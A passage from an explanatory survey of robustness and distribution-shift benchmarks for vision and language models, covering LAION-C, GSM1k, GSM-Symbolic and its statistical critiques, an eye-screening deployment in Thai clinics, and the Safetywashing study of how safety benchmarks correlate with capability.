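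*ImageNet-RIB* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) measures this problem by fine-tuning pretrained models on one shifted variant of ImageNet, such as a set of sketches, testing them on the others, and repeating this with each dataset in turn. Fine-tuning generally lowered accuracy on the other datasets. Models pretrained on the largest and most varied datasets started out the most robust but lost the most, and could end up less robust than models pretrained on smaller, less varied ones. Methods designed to stop a network from forgetting earlier training reduced these losses. Developers therefore have to test the fine-tuned model, because the original model's score may be a poor predictor of its robustness.

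### Which older benchmarks are saturated

The clearest evidence of saturation is for ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures, including noisy, blurred and badly compressed ones. They also tested many newer models on a version of ImageNet-C with only 16 broad classes. The scores levelled off at a high value, and accuracy fell only a little as the corruptions grew more severe. This version can no longer separate the best models well, though having fewer classes also makes it easier than the original.

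Among the natural shifts, CLIP in 2021 had little room for improvement on ImageNet-R, where it scored 88.9%, but much more on ObjectNet (72.3%) and ImageNet-Sketch (60.2%). Without published scores for the strongest general models of 2026, the scores of specialised vision models are a better guide. The best models in the LAION-C study reach about 90% on ImageNet itself, where further gains are hard to interpret because many of the pictures have more than one correct label.

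A saturated benchmark can still be useful for a small model or one trained only on ImageNet. ImageNet-C has a more basic problem than saturation when it is used on web-trained models, because we can't tell from a good score whether a model handles unfamiliar corruptions or has often seen them in training.

### LAION-C

LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C's realistic corruptions with six distortions that Li and colleagues expected to be rare even on the web:

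- Mosaic: small tiles from other pictures, matched by average colour, replace the original.
- Glitched: random regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate.
- Vertical lines: short, bent lines in the local average colour redraw the picture.
- Geometric shapes: between 150 and 1,000 circles, stars and other figures cover it.
- Stickers: between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other pictures cover it.
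- Luminance checkerboard: alternate squares of a grid become brighter or darker.

Each distortion has five severities. The team grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, chair and boat, and chose 273 validation pictures from each broad class. Applying every distortion at every severity gives about 131,000 pictures. The team set the highest severity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

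For comparison, 19 students classified pictures in a darkened laboratory. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a small bonus for good results. These are accuracies averaged over the five severities:

| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
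| EVA-02 | 66.8% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% |
| CLIP, large, fine-tuned | 57.3% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 51.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
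| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |

EVA and EVA-02 are large vision transformers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general models from 2024 that newer ones have since replaced.

In the 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, people did better than networks on nearly all distortions. On LAION-C, the best models roughly matched the best people on three distortions and were far ahead on the other three. But each student saw only two distortions, so the "best person" on each distortion is the best of only about six, and no single person achieved the overall 55.2%. People might also have scored higher with more time to look at each image.

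The models' largest leads may not come from recognising objects better. At the highest severity, shapes and stickers hide more than 90% of the object. Li and colleagues think that models use what remains of the background, which may be a shortcut. The models' mistakes also differ from people's. The team measured this with error consistency,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of pictures on which a model and a person are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each is right 60% of the time, chance gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. An actual agreement of 66% would make κ about 0.29. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45, and 1 would mean mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

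#### Does it restore a real shift?

Li and colleagues use two measurements to argue that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. Models score lower on LAION-C, and its pictures differ more from LAION's in the features that a CLIP network computes. The distance between the averages and spreads of those features was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. Low scores alone are weak evidence, because a distortion can make a picture hard by destroying the object in it. The feature distance is better evidence, but it compares whole collections and could miss a small number of LAION pictures that resemble those in LAION-C. Glitch art and photo mosaics are established genres online, and among billions of pictures even a rare style may have thousands of examples.

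To check whether the distorted pictures still held enough information to classify, the team fine-tuned the large CLIP model on over 336,000 of them. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. At the highest severity, accuracy on vertical lines rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, so the model's earlier errors on those pictures came mostly from unfamiliarity. Mosaics at the highest severity reached only 47.7%. For shapes and stickers, the paper's averages are inconsistent with its figures for each severity, so it is hard to say how solvable they are.

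A distortion can be rare on the web and still resemble something in a model's training. The EVA, EVA-02 and BEiT v2 models were trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, which Li and colleagues suggest may help with covered objects. The sticker scores fit this idea, since the four such models they list score between 35% and 53%, while the other pretrained vision models reach at most 25%. On shapes, though, the two BEiT models score less than 12%, far below the rest. If the training task explains the good sticker scores, it doesn't prepare a model for every kind of covering.

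The results also cast doubt on whether training on web images is enough for this kind of robustness. Two mid-sized transformers have almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 85.4% and 85.5%, but the one pretrained on LAION scores 36.4% on LAION-C, while the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K scores 47.1%. The models also divide images into patches of different sizes, so the pretraining data may not be the cause of the gap. Still, CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-R was so large that one might have expected some of it to appear on LAION-C.

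LAION-C therefore probably does restore a shift in how pictures look for most current models, but many of them won't meet that shift in use, since few cameras produce mosaics or bent lines. When 40 models are ranked on LAION-C and on ImageNet-C, about one pair in six changes order. A developer worried about fog or a dirty lens should give more weight to pictures with fog or dirt than to LAION-C, even if the model trained on similar pictures, because familiarity with likely damage is an advantage in practice. LAION-C is more useful for studying how models handle damage they weren't prepared for, but only while its distortions stay out of training. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it except for analysis.

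## Language models tested on fresh and altered questions

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. To decide whether a test poses a distribution shift, a researcher would have to compare it with the training text, which the developers of leading models rarely publish. Even with access, it would be hard to say what is unfamiliar to the model. A classifier trained on product reviews faces a shift when it has to judge film reviews, but a large language model has probably trained on plenty of both.

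Outsiders also lack a held-out sample of the training text, so they can't measure in-distribution accuracy or the gap. Instead, they compare a model's scores on two sets of questions, one of which they expect to be less familiar. There are four common substitutes for a known shift:

| Substitute | What it changes | What may also change |
|---|---|---|
| A re-collected test | Every question, but not the style | Difficulty |
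| Altered questions | Names, numbers or clauses | Difficulty and clarity |
| Questions dated after training | The facts or events involved | Topic and difficulty |
| Texts from another source | Style and subject | What the labels mean |

### Texts from another source

Early studies fine-tuned a model on one dataset and tested it on another for the same task. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) built such tests from seven datasets and compared older networks with pretrained transformers such as RoBERTa. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, an older network's score fell by more than 35% on the new source, while RoBERTa's rose. Larger transformers weren't always more robust, but more varied pretraining data seemed to help, as it later did for CLIP.

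*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that many of the shifts in such studies were too easy. Its benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, including judging sentiment and detecting toxic comments. Each task has one training dataset and three shifted test datasets, for a total of 20. The team chose test sets that differed from the training set in content and caused a large drop in performance. Overall, five robustness methods did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning, which is similar to the results on DomainBed and WILDS. The team also tested five large language models. Smaller fine-tuned models did better on in-distribution data, while large models given a few examples in the prompt did better on shifted data.

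As with WILDS, the team chose shifts that produced drops in accuracy, so the drops are little evidence of how harmful a typical shift is. A model can also lose accuracy because two teams of annotators disagree about what counts as toxic, even if it understands every comment.

### A school test written again

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models got over 95% of the test questions right, and many researchers suspected that some models had trained on those questions. Developers often remove training texts that share long runs of words with a public test, but this filter can miss reworded copies.

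In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested language models on GSM1k, a new set of problems inspired by the re-collection of ImageNet's test set. Their company, Scale AI, paid people to write the problems without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a set number of steps. Somebody else solved it without seeing the intended solution, and the team discarded it if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed this check and a general audit. Their answers were slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team dropped another 170 problems to make the two sets match, leaving 1,205.

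If the new problems were harder, lower scores on them would not be evidence of contamination. To check, the team asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may have been slightly easier. Two language models that the team considered too old to have trained on GSM8K also scored similarly on both sets, but this check is weak because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

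The team then tested more than 60 models. The last column gives the gap with a different prompt, which used other worked examples and another answer format:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap | Gap with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 points | 7.4 points |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 points | 3.4 points |
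| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 points | −0.6 points |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 points | 6.4 points |

Some model families, especially Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new questions at almost every size. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2 solved half of the new questions, so it had not simply memorised answers.

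Small gaps may be due to chance. For a model that gets about 80% right, the standard error of the difference between the two sets is

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/1319 + 1/1205)) ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

where 1,319 is the number of GSM8K test questions. A gap of less than about three points is therefore weak evidence for any single model. The paper's significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is. It labels its p-values as two-tailed, meaning that they count chance differences in either direction, but the numbers match one-tailed tests and are half as large as they should be. For Yi-34B-Chat's 3.5-point gap, the table gives 0.03 where the two-tailed value is 0.06.

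The measured gap also depends on the prompt. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeekMath seemed to do better on the new questions than on GSM8K, but under the other prompt it did 6.4 points worse. Its GSM8K score also rose from 18.7% to 76.0% with the change of prompt. Much of that rise may have come from the scoring program, which marks a correct answer wrong if it can't find it in the expected format. Zhang and colleagues found that the general pattern across model families held under both prompts, but the gap for a particular model often changed.

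#### Memorisation explains only part of it

If a model has trained on a text, it tends to assign that text a high probability. The team therefore measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test questions:

(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is a piece of the text, p is the probability the model gives it after the preceding pieces, and c is the number of characters. Models with higher values tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps and a fairly low value. The Llemma models had high values and almost no gap, although their developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the training data.

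A model can do unusually well on GSM8K without having trained on its test questions. Its developers may have trained it on very similar problems, or they may have kept whichever version scored best on GSM8K. Recht and colleagues looked for this second problem, called adaptive overfitting, in image classifiers. A strong model may also have trained on the test questions and still learned to solve new problems. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for Mistral Large, the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, because they doubt that its developers kept the test questions out of just one model's training data.

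The team kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025. A model trained since then may have seen the new questions too.

### The same questions with new details

Writing and checking 1,205 problems cost about $180,000. Templates are a cheaper way to produce fresh questions. For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by replacing names and numbers with variables. They set a range for each number and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They then filled in each template 50 times to produce 5,000 questions.

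They also made versions with more clauses, fewer clauses, or a clause that doesn't affect the answer. The table shows how this works for one of their questions, about the price of a phone call. The versions with new numbers, a single price and an irrelevant clause are invented here to complete the set:

| Version | Question in brief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | $0.60 a minute for 10 minutes, then $0.50. What does a 60-minute call cost? | $31 |
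| New numbers | $0.80 a minute for 15 minutes, then $0.40. What does a 50-minute call cost? | $26 |
| One clause fewer | $0.60 a minute throughout | $36 |
| One clause more | As in the base version, but $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes | $24 |
| Two clauses more | The same, with 25% off any bill above $10 | $18 |
| Irrelevant clause | The base version, but the caller also rang a friend yesterday | $31 |

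The team tested 25 models. These are some of the results from 2024:

| Model | The 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses more | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

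Most models did worse when the names and numbers in the questions changed, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. Adding irrelevant clauses lowered them by far the most. In the paper's best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

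Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models match new questions to patterns in their training data and don't genuinely reason. This is a much stronger conclusion than Zhang and colleagues', and it depends on three comparisons that each have problems. The comparison using extra clauses is the easiest to discount, because those questions take more work to solve, so a lower score needn't mean that the model found them unfamiliar. The other two, one with new details and one with irrelevant clauses, need more attention.

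#### How much of the drop is chance?

Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell by 5.9 points when the names and numbers in the questions changed. Its scores across the 50 sets of variants had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.4/√50, or about 0.5 points. The drop is therefore about 12 standard errors. Using a test of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for nearly all the models they checked.

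But the test treats 88.0% as the model's exact accuracy on the old questions, although it comes from a single set of 100. Suppose the original set is just one more draw with the same spread. The difference then has a standard error of

3.4 × √(1 + 1/50) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

and the drop is only about 1.7 standard errors, which would happen by chance roughly 9% of the time. That so many models lost accuracy doesn't settle the matter, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easy, every model would seem to decline.

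Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised a similar objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars tend to be far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that somebody who understands a problem should solve it every time, whatever names it uses, so a model that can solve the original but not a renamed copy has a weakness even if its average score stays the same. This is a fair point about consistency, since a model that got 80 questions right in each set, but a different 80 each time, would not be reasoning reliably. But it doesn't show that average accuracy falls on new versions, which is the claim that bears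 on contamination.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the original models again. They fitted a model of the form

logit P(correct) = (baseline for the template) + β × (1 if the question is a variant, 0 if it is an original).

Each template has its own baseline, so a question that is hard in all its versions doesn't distort β, the effect of the change. To estimate the uncertainty, the team drew 2,000 random samples of whole templates and fitted the statistical model to each. Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a significant change. For five of the eight, the effect was not significant under any of the four alternative prompts the team tried. Two of those prompts had the language model write a short Python program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

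With only 100 templates, the study could easily miss a drop of two or three points, so a result that isn't significant doesn't show that there was no drop. The study shows only that the evidence for a universal decline was weak.

#### Larger numbers

Długosz and colleagues found that the variants also contain systematically larger numbers than the originals, a difference unrelated to familiarity. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that every extra digit adds about 1. The total is 3.4 for 44 and 58, and 5.4 for 440 and 580. After they accounted for this difference, half of the remaining cases were no longer significant.

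Mirzadeh and colleagues thought arithmetic errors could not explain large drops. They found that 98.9% of the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's written answers were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows over several steps, because a model has to get every step right. If a question needs four calculations, and errors in them are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. Arithmetic alone would then account for 2.3 points of the model's 7.9-point drop.

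### Irrelevant clauses and newer models

Adding irrelevant clauses to the questions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1%, a drop too large to be explained by sampling. But a reader may think a clause is relevant even if its writer doesn't. People usually have a reason for mentioning that five kiwis are small, so a reader may guess that those five shouldn't be counted.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a forum post about tests run in March 2026, examined this possibility with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with irrelevant clauses were never public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117.

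With all the clauses included, accuracy fell almost as much as in 2024. With only the approved ones, it fell by between 0 and 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o's result is the most informative because Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the same model. The choice of clauses, rather than progress in AI, must therefore explain why its drop disappeared.

The filter may have been too strict. It rejected a clause that gave last month's sale price, which a careful reader would ignore when working out today's cost. Removing fair but tempting distractions like this along with the unfair ones makes the test easier. With Opus as the judge, the filter kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. But the two judges agreed only modestly, and a set of 117 questions is too small to reliably detect a drop of a few points.

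Ambiguity doesn't explain every mistake from 2024 either. In one of the original questions, Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, which were 10% lower last year, and the task is to find what he should pay now. The correct answer is $291. The o1-preview model took 10% off and answered $261.90, although nothing in the question suggests that Liam pays last year's prices.

Limited evidence suggests that the strongest newer models handle fresh and altered school problems well. The best models of 2024 already did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and the strongest models in the 2026 rerun showed no measurable weakness to clearly irrelevant clauses. The 2024 scores therefore shouldn't count as evidence that current models fail at altered school problems. They also can't show how current models do on harder mathematics or on tasks unlike anything in their training data. ARC-AGI-3 and similar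 benchmarks test models on unfamiliar tasks, but their scores can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

### Whether one score represents a whole test

Even on fresh questions, an average score can hide large differences between topics. A model can score 70% on a biology test by doing fairly well on every topic, or by doing very well on most and badly on one. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called HARMONY to tell such cases apart.

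They first sort a benchmark's questions into k groups, or subdomains, by how similar a model's predictions are on them. Write wᵢ for the share of questions in group i, aᵢ for the model's accuracy there, and μ for its overall accuracy. Each group then gets a weight

pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The number b depends on how much the accuracies typically vary, and is at least 0.02. A group whose accuracy is far from the average gets almost no weight. HARMONY is the entropy of the weights, divided by its largest possible value:

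HARMONY = −(1/log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

It is 1 when all the groups have equal weight and close to 0 when one group has nearly all of it. Three invented benchmarks, each with four groups and an average accuracy of 70%, show how it behaves:

| Share of questions in each group | Accuracy in each group | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 1.00 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 0.79 |
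| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 70%, 70%, 70%, 70% | 0.42 |

In the second case, the average hides a serious weakness, and HARMONY falls as it should. But it falls much further in the third, where every group's accuracy equals the average. A low value can therefore mean that the questions are spread unevenly across the groups, that the model's ability varies between them, or both. Anyone who reports HARMONY should also report each group's accuracy.

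Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured HARMONY on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, using 36 models from five families, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. HARMONY varied widely across the benchmarks. To see whether this affected accuracy, the team removed questions that were too similar to others, which usually raised HARMONY. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, which covers medical research. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the team's conclusion, because they removed more questions from benchmarks with low HARMONY, and removing more questions can itself cause a larger change in accuracy.

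HARMONY describes balance within a benchmark, not robustness to data from outside it. However, balance does affect robustness to subpopulation shift. For example, the model in the second row of the table would lose accuracy in a job where most questions came from the fourth group.

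## What robustness scores say about safety

The most direct reason to treat robustness scores as evidence about safety is that AI systems often fail in use because conditions differ from those in the tests. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists four problems: withstanding hazards (robustness), identifying hazards, steering what models do, and reducing hazards in deployment. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also makes robustness one of its main categories of AI safety problem.

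CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* describes how engineers and policymakers often have to judge a medical or aviation system before they can try it in the real world. A benchmark can substitute for a real-world trial if its distribution shift resembles the one the system will face. An eye-screening system in Thailand shows how much such a benchmark could have caught.

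### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. It had done about as well as specialists on stored photographs. Beede, Baylor and colleagues then watched nurses use it in 11 Thai clinics and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

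The system rejected photographs that it rated as too poor to grade, as a precaution against missing disease. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs. Many clinics couldn't darken the room to widen the patient's pupil and get a clearer picture. When the system rejected a photograph, the nurse had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong in it. Slow internet connections also held up the queue, and a two-hour outage at one clinic halved the number of patients screened that day.

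| Problem in the clinics | Could a robustness benchmark have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Refusal of dim or blurred photographs | Yes, if it used photographs from ordinary clinics and counted refusals |
| Slow uploads and lost connections | No, because testers run the model on stored pictures |
| Long journeys after a refusal | No, because the harm depends on the referral rule and where patients live |
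| Nurses discouraging patients from taking part, to spare them the journey | No, because this is how people responded to the system |

Even the first problem is easy to miss. Suppose the system rejects 21% of photographs and grades 90% of the rest correctly. Only 711 of every 1,000 photographs then get a correct answer, but testers who remove poor photographs beforehand would still report 90%.

Beede and colleagues studied how the clinics used the system, not how accurate its diagnoses were. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports that the system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease in Thai clinics. Its diagnoses therefore remained fairly accurate under the shift, even though the screening service had serious problems. A good robustness score would have been real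 evidence about the accuracy of the diagnoses, but almost no evidence about how well the service worked.

### If robustness comes with capability

A system that could grade dim photographs would have helped those patients. But safety researchers have limited time, and robustness may improve without their help as developers train larger models on more data.

Some people in AI safety had speculated that more data and computing power would not be enough to solve distribution shift. Hendrycks disagreed after Noisy Student and a Facebook study of networks pretrained on Instagram pictures showed large gains on benchmarks he had helped create. The Facebook study had reported no benefit on ImageNet-A, but Hendrycks checked the networks himself and found that the reported numbers had been computed incorrectly. More data raised accuracy to as much as 60%, still far below the 95% or more that he thought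 possible. He concluded that researchers could soon make image classifiers robust within the current paradigm.

CLIP's 77.1% accuracy on ImageNet-A, reported in 2021, supports his forecast for that benchmark. It doesn't settle his broader claim, because CLIP may have trained on similar pictures.

By 2022 some safety researchers had concluded from results like these that if robustness rises with general capability, a developer can improve a robustness score just by building a stronger model. For example, developers pursued pretraining mainly to make models more capable, and it also made them more robust. A project with a safety goal may therefore do the same work as a project to make AI more powerful, and could lead to dangerous systems sooner.

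These researchers therefore wanted evidence that a method improves safety by more than the general trend predicts. This resembles effective robustness, with general capability in place of in-distribution accuracy. For example, classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tend to be better at flagging unfamiliar inputs. Extending that trend to 100% accuracy gives a detection score of only about 88% out of a possible 100%, so a reliable detector would have to do better than the trend predicts.

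#### Does useful robustness work always add capability?

Some researchers proposed avoiding safety work that makes models generally more capable. In a LessWrong discussion of *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a critic called this a bad idea that would discourage valuable work on robustness and on RLHF, which trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A defender of the policy replied that most research on adversarial robustness doesn't make models generally more capable. The critic accepted that this was true of some robustness work, but argued that any work that makes practical systems more robust will make AI products more valuable, because unreliability keeps machine learning out of many applications.

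The defender and the critic were partly talking about different things. The defender meant general abilities such as prediction, reasoning and planning, and measured them in vision mainly by ImageNet accuracy. A method that helps an eye-screening program work in dim rooms could raise the program's commercial value without adding to those abilities. The critic's point therefore shows that a method that is useful in practice will almost certainly affect the AI business, which also pays for more powerful models, but it doesn't show that every useful robustness method speeds up dangerous AI.

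The critic also wanted researchers to weigh the side effect against the benefit, and proposed scoring work roughly as

safety progress − X × acceleration of AI,

where X is the harm from one unit of acceleration. One project might bring 1 unit of safety and no acceleration, and another 10 units of safety and 1 of acceleration. The second is better whenever X is below 9. A rule against all acceleration would reject it regardless.

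The critic roughly guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effect, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who similarly expected the incidental capability gains from safety research to be a small part of total progress. The post itself argues that the downsides are much higher than they may appear. These arguments lacked a measurement of which safety properties improve with capability.

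### Measuring the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, supplied one. The title is their word for presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Hendrycks was one of the team. They compared language models in four steps:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and tests of medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted more just because its scores were more spread out.
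2. They computed the first principal component, the set of weights w for which the weighted scores differ most between models.
3. They gave each model i a capabilities score, Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ × wⱼ, where Bᵢⱼ is its rescaled score on benchmark j.
4. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

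If no two models tie, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Model | Capabilities score | Accuracy on a shifted test | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4 | 40% | 52% |
| Q | −1 | 48% | 35% |
| R | 0 | 55% | 60% |
| S | 2 | 66% | 30% |
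| T | 5 | 63% | 45% |

On the shifted test, only S and T are out of order, so Σ dᵢ² is 2 and the correlation is 90%. On the attack test, Σ dᵢ² is 26 and the correlation is −30%. Ren and colleagues would suspect that the shifted test mostly measures capability, but they would not suspect this of the attack test.

Their main language results come from 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral. The first principal component captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' capability scores, so one number summarises them fairly well. The team also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. They estimated compute as 6 × number of parameters × number of pieces of training text when developers hadn't published it. For image models, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capabilities score.

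To judge what counts as high, they noted that two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. They treated anything below 40% as low. These are their results for adversarial robustness:

| Benchmark | What it contains | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 | 97.9% | – |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions written to fool older language models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
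| AdvGLUE | Language questions with typos, paraphrases and other changes | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar changes, tuned against newer models | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to get around a model's refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model wrote and refined | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | Strings of text that a search program found | −28.4% | −9.2% |
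| PGD | Tiny changes to ImageNet pictures, computed to cause errors | −41.8% | – |

A model's ImageNet accuracy almost completely determines its rank on ImageNet-A. This isn't necessarily true of every robustness benchmark, since data augmentation has raised scores on ImageNet-R while barely changing ordinary accuracy.

### Why static and dynamic tests differ

Ren and colleagues suggest that static adversarial tests are more prone to safetywashing than dynamic attacks. Static tests use fixed items, so the pictures in ImageNet-A and the questions in ANLI stayed the same while newer models got better. Ren and colleagues think such tests may once have measured something distinct, but that they now largely track overall performance. AdvGLUE's alterations hardly changed the correlation with capability, which was 65.5% for AdvGLUE and 61.7% for the ordinary language tasks behind it.

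PGD, or projected gradient descent, makes a new attack for each picture and model. It starts with a change δ and repeatedly updates it:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of the loss), −8/255, 8/255).

The gradient shows which way to alter each pixel to increase the model's error, α is the size of the step, and clipping keeps the change too small for people to notice easily. The program searches for new mistakes in each model it tests, rather than reusing those of an older model.

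The distinction explains the image results better than the language results. The human jailbreaks are a fixed list of 1,405 templates, and the team used TAP and GCG as transfer attacks, so it did not generate new prompts for each model it tested. These tests were therefore partly static too, yet none correlated highly with capability. A more likely explanation is that jailbreak tests reward refusal, which depends on how the developer trained the model, whereas ANLI and AdvGLUE reward correct answers, which a more capable model is more likely to give. A more capable model may even be better at following a complicated jailbreak.

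Ren and colleagues' robustness results for image models come from 63 adversarially trained networks. This training tends to lower ordinary accuracy, so the negative correlation for PGD may partly reflect how strongly each developer applied it. The correlation still gives no reason to expect higher accuracy alone to protect a classifier from attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that attackers can beat game-playing programs like AlphaZero that are far stronger than any human. Great ability in ordinary conditions therefore doesn't guarantee robustness in the worst case.

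### From a correlation to research priorities

Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to focus on problems that won't shrink as models grow. Under that advice, work that only raises ImageNet-A scores would have low priority. The team summarises its case and answers readers' objections in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper.

One reader objected that the correlations reflect how AI has developed so far rather than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may also have given newer models more safety training. Capability and safety would then rise together even if neither caused the other. A researcher could also lower a correlation by including more models with special safety training. The team largely accepted this. They don't claim that a correlation will persist for more capable models or new training methods,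 and they think the method makes most sense among models trained in similar ways. For example, TruthfulQA, one of their benchmarks, which tests for common misconceptions, seemed less correlated with capability when models were weaker.

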